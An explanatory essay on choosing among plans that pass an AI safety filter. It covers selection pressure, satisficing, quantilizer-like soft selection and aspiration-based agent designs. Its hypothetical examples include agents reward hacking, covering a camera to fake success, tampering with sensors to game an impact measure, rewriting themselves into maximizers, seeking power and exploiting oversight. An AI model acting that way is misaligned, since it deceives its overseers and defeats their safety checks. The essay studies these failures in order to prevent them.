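# The tie-breaker problem: choosing among plans that all pass a safety filter

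## What a safety filter leaves undecided

A safety filter is a test that sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable. A plan here is any candidate course of action or output, such as a sequence of robot movements, a computer program, or an answer to a question. The test can misclassify plans, and it doesn't choose among the ones that pass. If four hundred plans pass, someone or something still has to pick the one to carry out, and the rule for picking can matter as much as the test. The tie-breaker problem is how to find a rule that doesn't undo the safety gained by filtering.

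Suppose a buyer considers only used cars with a roadworthiness certificate. The inspection is the filter, and the certified cars are the *passing set*, which includes a few with cracked frames that the inspector missed. To choose one, the buyer needs another criterion, a *selector*, and price is the obvious one. But a cracked frame gives the seller a reason to sell the car cheaply, so the cheapest certified car is more likely to have one than the average certified car. Another buyer ranks the same cars by top speed. The inspection covered brakes, lights and tyres, but not speed, and the fastest certified car may be a racing conversion that is unsuitable for everyday driving.

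Control engineers use "safety filter" to mean more than a pass-or-fail test. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes an automatic mechanism that continuously monitors an autonomous system and modifies its intended actions when it detects a risk. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides such a mechanism into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for overriding actions that fail the check. The pass-or-fail test in the tie-breaker problem corresponds only to the monitor.

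Ties arise only when a machine has several candidate actions to choose from, and designers break them in different ways. The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) discards every action whose predicted risk exceeds a user-set limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the robot takes the sampled action that passes the filter and is closest to the one it was about to take.

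*Hard selection* (argmax) always takes the plan with the highest selector score. *Soft selection* draws a plan at random, and a better score raises a plan's chances only by a limited factor. A common formula makes each plan's probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 every plan is equally likely, and as β grows the draw approaches hard selection.

One can measure how strongly a rule selects by comparing it with a *base distribution*, the probabilities with which some trusted source, such as a person or a pretrained model, would produce each plan. A plan's *density ratio* is its probability under the selection rule divided by its probability under the base distribution. If a sensible friend would buy a particular car one time in 200, and the buyer's rule picks that car every time, the ratio is 200. *KL divergence* measures the overall shift from the base distribution, in nats, as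 the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the plans the rule picks. A rule that leaves the base distribution unchanged scores 0 nats, and the car buyer's rule scores ln 200, or about 5.3.

The selector's number is a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the *true value*, which is what people care about. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers per line of code. The number of lines was a proxy for useful software. *Overoptimization* means selecting so hard on the proxy that true value falls.

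The question is when choosing within the passing set brings back the extreme optimization that the filter was meant to prevent. The two car buyers face different versions of this problem. Cars with cracked frames tend to be cheap, so ranking by price concentrates the inspector's mistakes at the top of the list. The racing conversion causes trouble because it pushes an unchecked quantity as far as it will go, even though the inspector correctly found every part on the checklist sound. A more careful inspection using the same checklist would therefore help the bargain hunter but not the speed enthusiast.

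### A thousand passing plans

Suppose 1,000 plans pass a filter, including 10 harmful ones it missed. A uniformly random choice picks a harmful plan 1% of the time.

Now add a selector. Let the scores of the 990 harmless plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the harmful plans score 2 points higher on average, with the same spread. Under hard selection the chance of picking a harmful plan is

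∫ 10 φ(x − 2) Φ(x − 2)⁹ Φ(x)⁹⁹⁰ dx ≈ 0.666,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal score falls below x. The integrand is the chance that one of the ten harmful plans scores x while the other nine and all 990 harmless plans score less. So the top scorer is harmful about two times in three. The best of 990 harmless plans scores about 3.2 on average, and the best of the ten harmful ones about 3.5. A head start of two points is enough for ten plans to beat a crowd ninety-nine times as large.

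How often hard selection picks a harmful plan depends on how the scores relate to harm. If harmful and harmless plans have the same distribution of scores, it picks a harmful plan 1% of the time, the same as a random draw. If harmful plans score 2 points lower, the risk falls to about three in a million. Selection is equally strong whether the outcome is nearly always safe or usually harmful. In every case, the chosen plan has a density ratio of 1,000 relative to a uniform draw, and the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Hard selection magnifies any correlation between score and harm, and softer selection magnifies it less. When harmful plans tend to score higher, a random draw from the hundred best scorers picks a harmful plan about 7.5% of the time.

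If the passing set shrinks to 100 plans, one of them harmful, the filter's error rate stays the same, but the top scorer is harmful 32% of the time instead of 67%. A larger search with the same filter and selector is therefore more dangerous. If the set has 1,000 plans again, and the harmful ones score no better on average but with twice the spread, the top scorer is still harmful a little over 40% of the time. Hard selection depends on the upper tail of the scores, so it isn't enough for a designer to check that the average score of harmful plans is unremarkable.

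*Goodhart's Curse*, the title of the LessWrong entry, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the way optimizing a proxy tends to find the places where the proxy overstates true value. Using a selector after a safety filter allows two such errors, because a plan can falsely appear safe or useful.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a trained policy proposed several short sequences of movements, and a deliberately inaccurate simulator predicted whether each would violate a safety constraint and how far it would advance the task. In one analysis, the researchers kept only the candidates with no predicted violation and chose the one with the best task score. Any unsafe choice was therefore one whose violation the simulator had failed to predict. There were 95 such choices with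 5 candidates per decision and 161 with 75.

Part of that rise may be due to the larger number of decisions counted. With only 5 candidates, the researchers excluded 268 decisions because no candidate passed, whereas with 75 candidates every decision had at least one that passed. Their other experiments avoid this problem because the number of decisions varied by less than 1%. In those experiments, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the faulty simulator made the arm respond too weakly to commands, and from 16 to 42 when it made the arm respond too strongly.

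In the same experiments, selection still helped on average. Across all 60 tasks and all the simulator errors, going from 1 candidate to 75 lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate simulator would have lowered it to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors removed most of the benefit. Soft selection recovered some of that benefit. With the over-responsive arm, a moderate β cut the violation rate from 9.5% under hard selection to 7.2%, though Khattar and colleagues found no single β that worked best for every kind of error.

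### Extremes that the filter never measured

The thousand-plan example assumes a fixed list of plans, but a capable planner can keep inventing new ones, and the speed enthusiast's problem then becomes serious. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that knows its environment and carries out whichever policy maximizes a proxy reward for outcomes, and compares it with an agent whose behavior reflects no knowledge of the environment or of human preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network is an example of the second kind, and it would most likely fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

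Under the conditions of the theorems, random or simple behavior is safe, and catastrophe happens when an agent competently pursues the wrong target. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids disaster and also produces valuable outcomes. This is encouraging for soft selection, which also limits how strongly an agent pursues a score, although weakening a planner is a different intervention from softening its final choice.

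The model contains no safety filter, but one can apply it to the tie-breaker problem by treating the selector as the proxy reward and the filter as additional information about what people want. Whether the filter is enough to make the choice safe then depends on how much information it carries. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would require an impractically large number of bits about the designer's preferences. A checklist of a dozen known hazards carries few bits, and the planner would be free to maximize its score among all the plans the checklist didn't rule out. A filter that admitted only a narrow range of familiar behavior would leave little room for extremes.

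### Satisficing, and the tie that Simon noticed

The idea of accepting any option that meets a threshold is much older than machine planners. The economist Herbert Simon called it *satisficing*. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933-1947)*, dates the concept to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, which disagreed with economists who saw administrators as maximizers.

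*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) later gave a formal version, in which a pay-off is either 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory). The decision maker looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. For instance, a person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon anticipated the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000 even though both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next.

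Simon also saw that several options might be satisfactory, and added the rule that the decision maker should take the first one found. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) included this rule in the definition of satisficing. The decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for, and stops searching after finding one that meets it. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, turned this procedure into an algorithm for simulated managers, based on sequential search, an aspiration level and a stopping rule.

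The order of search therefore determines which plan is chosen, and Simon said little about what sets that order. He observed that a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without looking for another, and that it is hard to predict which mate that will be. This hardly matters in chess, since one forced mate is as good as another. It matters a great deal for a planner that examines candidates from the highest score down, because the first acceptable plan it finds is also the highest-scoring acceptable plan. Satisficing then becomes hard selection, even though the stopping rule hasn't changed.

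Simon's account comes close to maximizing in two other places. When several offers exceed the house seller's price on the same day, the seller takes the highest. Aspirations also rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, which tends to leave only one or very few options that still qualify. By 1978 Simon granted that choice with adjustable aspirations might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice once the costs of search are counted. This wasn't a problem for his purposes, because he wanted to explain how people with limited information and limited ability to calculate manage to decide at all, and a sale price is very close to what a house seller wants. A planner that can score a million candidates quickly doesn't need to stop early, and its score may be a much poorer guide to what people want than a sale price is.

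Philosophers have debated whether it is ever reasonable to satisfice, that is, to choose a good enough option when a better one is available. In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) answers three standard objections but concedes that a positive argument for satisficing is still missing. In one reply, he compares satisficing with the case of Buridan's ass, the donkey between two equally good bales of hay. If an agent could give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack, and only the total mattered, the same reason would justify either choice. Tucker holds that, in the same way, the fact that an option is good enough can justify taking it even when a better one is also available. This defends the freedom to choose any plan that passes the filter, but a tie-breaker has to narrow that choice, and if being good enough is the only reason available, it supports every passing plan equally.

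### The same gap in control engineering

Engineers who adopted satisficing ran into the tie when choosing a controller. They give each possible controller one index for its benefits, such as keeping a system stable, and another for its costs. A controller is satisficing if its benefit index is at least as large as its cost index multiplied by an aspiration level, a term they took from Simon's theory. Earlier research had shown how to describe the entire set of satisficing controllers, but Han and Modares (2020) remark in *A Satisficing Control Design Framework with Safety and Performance Guarantees* that "it is not clear how to choose one control strategy" from that set.

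One approach is to optimize. An algorithm starts with a controller known to be safe, estimates its long-run cost, looks for a controller with a lower cost that still satisfies a mathematical safety condition, and repeats. Where safety and performance conflict, the algorithm preserves safety and gives up as little performance as it can. The satisficing set thus becomes the boundary of an optimization problem, although Simon had proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimization.

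For the systems Han and Modares consider, this is a sensible choice. They assume that the equations of motion are known, that outside disturbances stay below a stated size, and that the designer has specified the unsafe states. Under those assumptions, their filter lets no harmful plans through for the optimizer to find. The cost function penalizes deviations of the system's state and the effort of controlling it, so minimizing it is unlikely to produce bizarre behavior. The choice is justified by the accurate model and the simple cost function, not by the controller's membership in the satisficing set. If a learned filter sometimes erred, or the score omitted something people care about, the same procedure would still pick the highest-scoring plan that passed, which could be one of the ten harmful plans.

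## Arbitrary and random choice: an agent told to paint one car pink

An owner tells a powerful AI agent to paint one car pink and wants it to stop once that's done. *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, uses this example to show how hard it is to specify when an agent should stop. The article calls the behavior the owner wants mild optimization, which means the agent accepts a car that is pink enough and doesn't keep improving the twentieth decimal place of its score.

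Capping the reward doesn't make an agent mild. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds no utility. The agent can't be certain of success, because the paint may peel or its camera may be faulty, so it maximizes the probability of success. If each paint job fails independently one time in a thousand, painting one car succeeds with probability 0.999, painting two with probability 0.999999, and painting k with probability 1 − 10^(−3k). Each extra car raises this probability but never brings it to 1, so the agent always has a reason to paint another. Arbital gives a general condition for this behavior: if every plan has a better alternative that uses slightly more energy, the agent will use up all available energy.

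With a threshold, the agent can at least stop. Suppose it may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of producing a pink car. Painting one car now qualifies, but so does turning whole galaxies into pink cars, with a probability of 0.99999999. The threshold is a filter that tests only whether a plan would work, so both plans pass. A stricter threshold makes things worse because, on the figures above, requiring 0.99999999 would rule out every plan that painted fewer than three cars.

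### Plans that create a maximizer

Some qualifying plans replace the agent itself. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth one unit and the target is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong then compared two agents with the same utility function U. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

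E[U, given a maximizer of U] ≥ E[U, given a satisficer of U],

unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. A satisficer that could reach its target by a complicated strategy could therefore also reach it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self. For an agent that can edit its own code, this may be the easier route.

The argument does not fully support the title. A commenter asked why an agent already above its threshold would become a maximizer. The reply was that doing so would also satisfy the requirement. This makes the change permissible but gives the agent no reason to prefer it to painting one car.

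A satisficer sometimes has a reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer. A commenter called BruceyB imagined Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer, Sally will accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10 and expect exactly 9, so her only satisfactory option is to rewrite herself as one.

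An agent that can't edit itself may still build a maximizer to do the job. Its reasoning may also include many steps where, as Arbital points out, taking the highest-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficer approves of its own way of choosing, but also of other ways, so it may not stay mild.

The 2011 discussion also raised the tie-breaker problem. One commenter expected a satisficer to choose a guaranteed 20 paperclips over a 90% chance of an astronomical number. Someone replied that both options exceed the target, so the agent is indifferent and "will need some sort of tie-breaker." Another participant asked what happens when the agent has two ways of satisfying its goals, and suggested that a good enough answer might make a safe satisficer possible.

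Maximizers face ties too, but rarely, and theorists can settle them by convention. Marklund and colleagues, for instance, number all possible outcome distributions in advance and choose the lowest-numbered one among those tied for best. A satisficer faces ties constantly, so a convention like that would determine most of what it did.

*Defining a limited satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that the usual definition of a satisficer leaves its behavior undefined. The definition does not require an agent to make the minimum effort to reach its goal or to disturb the world no more than it must, though Armstrong notes that many people picture a satisficer this way. An agent that could paint the car in an hour might first cover the city in cameras and still meet the definition.

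Armstrong responded by listing the missing requirements. The agent shouldn't have large effects for small gains in utility. It shouldn't effectively help a maximizer of its own goal, or effectively resist an agent working against that goal. Its existence should also matter little to agents with other goals. These requirements would act as extra filters. Armstrong offered them as features to aim for, not as a finished design.

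### Drawing a plan at random

The obvious fix is to choose at random. The agent generates proposals for a fixed number of rounds, then picks one of those that meet the threshold, each with equal probability. If none qualifies, it does nothing.

Choosing at random is safer than maximizing when the designers have overlooked some route to disaster. A maximizer takes that route whenever it scores best, while a random draw selects it only as often as it appears among the qualifying plans. A longer search can increase the risk from a maximizer, but it doesn't increase the risk from a random draw if the proportion of harmful plans stays the same.

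A random draw also takes the final choice away from the agent. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* describes an agent whose overseer rates many strategies as good, so the agent chooses among them arbitrarily, even though some are bad. *Unexploitable search* raises the same concern about tasks with many acceptable solutions, where a misaligned system could exploit its freedom to choose among them. A random draw that the agent doesn't control removes only part of this freedom if the agent also writes the proposals, because it still determines which plans can be drawn.

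All of this assumes that bad plans are rare among those that qualify. The post on informed oversight proposed a form of soft selection, in which the agent's choices stay close to a reference distribution but favor highly rated strategies. A commenter objected that unintended solutions may be common, because a good plan has to get every step right, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step may be free to vary in all the others. A reply accepted the point and added that the designer would also have to make sure the resulting mixture of solutions was desirable.

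Bad plans can far outnumber good ones. As an invented example, suppose a painting plan has ten steps with 20 options each, and only two options at each step are sound. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 good plans. Suppose also that one option for the first step is to stick pink film over the agent's camera. Every plan that begins this way appears to succeed, whatever the other nine steps are, and there are 20⁹ = 512 billion of them. If a second check caught all but one in a million, 512,000 would remain, and a random draw from the remaining plans would pick one of them 99.8% of the time. Most would be useless rather than dangerous, because nine arbitrary steps rarely accomplish anything, but they would be dangerous if a competent planner had filled in those steps.

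The larger the proportion of harmful proposals, the more accurate the filter therefore has to be. If the filter passes every harmless plan, the odds of picking a harmful one are the odds before filtering multiplied by the fraction of harmful plans that the filter misses. When harmful proposals outnumber harmless ones ten to one, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves an even chance of picking a harmful plan. Reducing that chance to 1% would require catching about 99.9%. The proportion of harmful proposals depends on how the planner searches, so one would have to measure it for each planner.

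The result also depends on how one counts plans. If there are ten ways to paint each car, there are ten plans for painting one car and a million for painting six. A uniform draw from all the plans for one to six cars picks a six-car plan 90% of the time and a one-car plan about once in 111,000 draws. Large plans have more details to vary, so there are more of them. A quantilizer (described in a later section) avoids this by drawing from a base distribution of ordinary behavior, in which someone asked to paint a car rarely paints six.

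### Random steering and random destinations

A theorem in Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also relies on this kind of counting. A decision rule is *retargetable* if changing one of its inputs, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a maximizer goes right under four of them.

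Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the options whose expected utility meets a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 qualify. In the two orders where death is worth 0, Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit both qualify, so Pac-Man survives half the time, and death is not the more likely choice in any of the six orders.

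Averaged over the six orders, the maximizer survives two times in three. So does the satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold, and so does an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random. The averages match because a rule that responds only to utilities treats all three outcomes alike across the full set of orders, so it picks each one a third of the time.

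The general version compares a small set of options with a larger one that contains n separate copies of it. Each copy is a part of the large set that the small set turns into when the labels of some outcomes are swapped, and the swaps must leave the agent's full range of options unchanged. For any utility function, at least n times as many ways of reassigning its values to outcomes make the agent more likely to choose from the large set as make it more likely to choose from the small set. This holds for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers and agents that use the exponential formula for soft selection. An agent usually has to stay active and keep its options open to reach the larger set, so Turner and Tadepalli conclude that such agents tend to seek power.

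The theorem doesn't imply that random behavior is dangerous. As Turner and Tadepalli put it, turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Suppose an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* randomly picks a screen it could reach after 1,000 steps, then plays to reach it. It will usually leave the first room, because far more of those screens lie outside. An agent that chooses each action at random is unlikely to find the way out, and one well-known learning algorithm never got out.

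The safety of a random draw therefore depends on where the proposals come from. Two versions of the car-painting agent could both draw uniformly from the options above a threshold. If the first strings together random actions and keeps the sequences that produce a pink car, their other effects will mostly be aimless. If the second chooses at random among all the reachable futures that contain a pink car, and then plans competently to bring its choice about, it will probably choose a future very unlike the present.

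Turner and Tadepalli note that their result doesn't apply to a decision rule that isn't retargetable. They add that it is less worrying if the agent's goals match human interests, or if the rule is retargetable only over immediate actions and not over final outcomes. They also didn't see how to extend their central theorem to some more realistic settings, such as partially observable environments with infinitely many states. A separate safety filter that removed most of the plans that gain power could break the symmetry the theorem needs, because the larger set might no longer contain copies of the smaller one.

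Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes an earlier theorem about maximizers, which Turner and Tadepalli generalized, and questions how much we can learn from what holds for "most" utility functions. Thorstad compares someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 with an imaginary counterpart who has those values swapped. Thorstad argues that the person could not easily have turned out like the counterpart, and that training may likewise make dangerous values much less likely than counting utility functions suggests. Power in these theorems also means only the ability to achieve a range of goals, which would also benefit an agent that wanted to save the whales.

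Thorstad also objects by replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The theorem then implies that most utility functions favor entering Dreamland. If agents would behave that way, designers could easily solve the problem by adding a Dreamland. If intelligent agents would notice that the states are all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to their behavior in the first place.

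These are good objections to predicting an agent's goals by counting. They are weaker against a uniform draw, which gives every item on its list the same weight. If the list has a thousand versions of counting sheep, or of a harmful plan, the draw is a thousand times more likely to pick one of them than a plan listed once. When the goal is already known, as with the pink car, we don't need to consider reassigned utilities, and the risk is the proportion of qualifying plans that do harm.

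### Choosing the plan with the least impact

Instead of leaving the choice to chance, a designer could rank the qualifying plans by how little they disturb the world. In the discussion of Armstrong's limited satisficer, a commenter wrote this rule as

min n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀,

where u(x) measures how well plan x achieves the goal, u₀ is the threshold, and n(x) measures effort and harmful side effects. An agent asked to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains early in its search. Launching a satellite to block the sun would come much later, and destroying the sun so late that the agent would almost certainly never get to it. With proposals in this order, Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option picks the gentlest one.

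Another commenter pointed out that people tend to assume that disturbing the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone takes hardly more effort than just making ten paperclips, effort barely distinguishes the two plans, and the agent may take whichever its search finds first. So n(x) has to measure harm directly and accurately.

Arbital warns that minimizing such a measure is hard optimization. An agent that painted the car with the least possible impact would search through strange, extreme plans to lower its impact score in the twentieth decimal place, and that search would tend to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. For instance, if the measure counted only the changes that sensors recorded, the winning plan might be one that interfered with the sensors. With an accurate measure, harmful plans would almost never win, but a wider search makes any flaw more dangerous.

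Arbital would prefer an agent that has a small, clearly achievable goal and that stops reducing its impact once it is fairly low. A limit on impact would rule out the galaxies of pink cars without rewarding the agent for tiny further reductions. But the limit is another pass-or-fail test, so if many plans pass it, the agent still needs a way to choose among them.

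## Extra safety criteria: an agent told to bring home fourteen apples

An agent has a week to bring home fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six or eat up to six, and to keep things simple it may eat apples it doesn't have yet. That gives it 13 choices a day, and 965,644 weekly schedules end with exactly fourteen apples. About three in four of these schedules include at least one day at the six-apple limit, so a random pick wouldn't be especially moderate. A designer who wants steadier behavior needs another criterion for choosing among them.

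The task comes from *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a sequence of posts by the SatisfIA project, which the mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The project designs agents that aim for a target instead of maximizing a score. A climate-managing system, for instance, might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. Unlike a satisficer, a SatisfIA agent can miss its target as badly with fifteen apples as with thirteen.

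Many policies (rules for acting in each situation) will hit such a target, and the project is about how to use that freedom to make the agent safer. Heitzig doesn't want to choose among them uniformly at random, since unsafe policies may be too common.

### How the agent hits its target

The target, which the project calls an *aspiration*, applies to the expected total, meaning the average over many repetitions of the task. The agent could hit it in a terrible way, by harvesting as much as possible all week with probability 2/3 and eating as much as possible with probability 1/3. It would end with either 42 apples or minus 42, for an average of exactly 14. If the quantity were global temperature, the same method might toss a weighted coin to choose between a runaway greenhouse effect and an ice age.

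The project's algorithm works one step at a time instead. Before the agent acts, the algorithm computes the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still reach from each state and after each possible action. Each pair of totals forms a *feasibility interval*.

In another of the project's examples, an agent at home should buy 2.5 apples on average from a market that sells packs of three. It can buy one pack or two. Walking is sure to get it there, so the interval for walking is 3 to 6 apples. Public transport gets it there in time only two times in three, so that interval is 2 to 4. Staying at home gives 0.

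The agent now sets an aspiration for each action, by taking the point in that action's interval closest to 2.5. This is 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. It then picks one under-achieving action, whose aspiration is at most 2.5, and one over-achieving action, whose aspiration is at least 2.5. If it picks staying and walking, it walks with probability

p = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6

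and otherwise stays at home. When it walks it buys three apples, so the average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

Public transport matches the target by itself, so the agent could also take it without randomizing, but it would then have to adjust its aspiration on arrival. Since 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the new aspiration is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. The agent meets it by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise. Since the agent reaches the market with probability 2/3, its overall expectation is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

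The project proved that this procedure hits the target exactly, on average, if the agent's world model predicts the probabilities correctly and the target lies within the first feasibility interval. The proof works for any valid pair of under- and over-achieving actions, so a designer can choose the pair by any criterion and still hit the target on average. For the same reason, the proof does not show that the chosen actions are safe.

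### Two criteria against extreme actions

One criterion is to keep each action's aspiration close to the current one, which tends to reduce the variation in the final total. This doesn't help on the first day of the apple task, because the agent can still reach fourteen after any of its 13 choices. All of them get the best possible score, zero, and remain tied.

The project then tried two simple measures of extremity. Each one looks at where a number lies within its possible range, and equals 0 at the midpoint and 1 at either end:

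extremity = 4 × (relative position − ½)².

*Extremity of aspiration* applies this to what the agent still aims for after choosing an action. If it harvests *a* apples on the first day, it has 14 − *a* left to find in six days, during which it could gain or lose at most 36, so the extremity is ((14 − *a*)/36)². An agent that minimizes this harvests as much as it can, so it takes six apples on the first day, six on the second, and the last two on the third. Then it rests for four days.

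*Extremity of Delta* applies the formula to the day's change in the stock of apples, which the project calls Delta. The extremity is (a/6)², which is lowest when the agent does nothing. The agent idles for four days, because after each of them it can still collect fourteen apples in the days left. Idling on the fifth day would leave only two days, enough for at most twelve apples, so it has to harvest two that day and six on each of the last two days.

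So two measures meant to prevent extreme actions each produce two days at the limit. With one measure those days come at the start of the week, and with the other they come at the end. Collecting two apples a day would have met the target without any extreme action.

The posts attribute the problem to criteria that evaluate one step at a time and ignore what the agent will have to do later. This is right about extremity of Delta. If the agent minimized the sum of (a/6)² over the whole week, it would harvest two apples a day, for a sum of 0.78. Harvesting nothing for four days and then 2, 6 and 6 apples gives a sum of 2.11.

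But even a planner with perfect foresight would still take the same extreme action if it minimized extremity of aspiration, because the measure doesn't describe the moderation the designer had in mind. Harvesting early leaves fewer apples to find on every later day, so 6, 6, 2 also has the lowest sum over the week, at 0.05, compared with 0.67 for the even schedule. The measure rewards an agent for keeping its remaining task easy, which it can do by working hard at the start.

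### Adding criteria, or limiting the trade between them

The next idea was to add the two measures together. In the posts, the agent still harvests six apples on the first day, then 4, 2 and 1, and the last apple on one of the remaining days. For the first day, harvesting six apples gives (14 − 6)² + 6² = 100, while harvesting five gives (14 − 5)² + 5² = 106.

Those are raw squared differences, but the definitions divide each difference by the size of its range. With that division, the agent idles on the first day, harvests 1, 1, 1 and 2 apples on the next four, and takes 4 and 5, in either order, on the last two. It no longer reaches the six-apple limit. Whether the sum produces an extreme action therefore depends on how the designer scales its parts, and according to the posts, any scaling factors need a justification.

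A sum also lets a very good score on one criterion make up for a very bad score on another. The project suggests borrowing a formula from economics to limit this:

L = 1 − (Σ bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on criterion i, between 0 and 1, and the weights bᵢ add up to 1. With ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, the worst score counts for more, and in the limit of minus infinity L equals the largest single loss. Suppose one action has losses of 0 and 0.9 and another has 0.45 on both. With equal weights, the average treats them as equally good. At ρ = −1 the first has a combined loss of 0.82 and the second stays at 0.45.

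The posts don't apply this rule to the apples, but it works well in that case. If the agent minimizes the larger of the two properly scaled extremities, it harvests two apples on the first day, because ((14 − 2)/36)² and (2/6)² are both 1/9, and harvesting any other number would make one of them larger. The same balance holds on each later day, so the agent harvests two apples a day all week, even though it never looks more than one step ahead.

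| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples harvested, days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Extremity of aspiration | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of Delta | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of raw squared differences | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple |
| Sum of the scaled extremities | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |
| The larger scaled extremity | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The schedule came out even partly by luck, because the task has the same limit every day and the two measures happen to err in opposite directions. Two measures that missed the same problem wouldn't correct each other, however strictly a designer limited the trade-off between them.

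### Softening the last choice

More generally, the project advises against minimizing any of these criteria or any combination of them, however well designed. The designer may have forgotten some aspect of safety, which would make the combined measure another misspecified objective. The agent should use the combined measure only for soft selection, with a *softmin* rule that weights each action by exp(−β × L(a)), the usual exponential formula with a loss in place of a score.

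Instead of guessing a suitable β, the designer can choose how many times more likely the best-scoring action is than the worst. Setting β = η / (max L − min L) makes this odds ratio equal to e^η. With an odds ratio of 10 and extremity of Delta as the loss, the agent idles on the first day about 15% of the time. It harvests or eats six apples about 3% of the time, compared with 15% under a uniform draw.

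The odds ratio also limits the damage from a bad criterion. No action can be more than e^η times as likely as it would be under a uniform draw from the same candidates. Suppose one of 13 actions is harmful, and a faulty criterion gives it a loss of 0 and the others a loss of 1. An agent using hard selection would always pick the harmful action. With an odds ratio of 10, the agent picks it 45% of the time, which is still bad.

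If the criterion is correct, the soft rule is riskier than hard selection. Suppose the harmful action has a loss of 1 and the other twelve have a loss of 0. Hard selection never picks the harmful action, but the soft rule picks it 0.8% of the time, and over seven such days the risk grows to 5.6%. The cap also applies per step, so the probability of a particular sequence of actions can shift much further in a long task.

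A chain of filters avoids some of that risk. The agent first discards every action with a poor score on one criterion, keeping those with

L₁(a) ≤ min L₁ + 0.1 × (max L₁ − min L₁).

The agent then filters the remaining actions by a second criterion, and so on, and uses the last criterion only to make a soft, partly random choice. If a filter detects a clearly harmful action, it removes that action before the final choice, so the agent can't pick it however random that choice is.

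The agent's choice depends heavily on the order of the filters. If the agent filters the first day's choices by extremity of Delta, only −1, 0 and 1 remain, and a soft choice by extremity of aspiration favors 1, an almost idle day. In the reverse order, only 5 and 6 remain, and the soft choice favors 5, an almost maximal day. Since each threshold is relative to the best available score, at least one action always passes, even when every action is dangerous.

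### From a target number to a target range

Exact targets can force an agent into very precise behavior. If the expected total must equal one number, the set of successful policies has one dimension fewer than the set of all policies, so a small random change to a successful policy will usually make it miss the target. The project therefore extended the algorithm to *aspiration intervals*, which replace the single number with a range. The agent picks its two candidate actions by comparing the midpoints of intervals, and the same kind of proof shows that the expected total falls within the range.

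For the apple task, widening the target from exactly 14 to between 12 and 16 increases the number of acceptable schedules from just under a million to about 4.9 million. Having more schedules to select from can help when the safety criteria are good, but it can also add risk when a criterion is bad.

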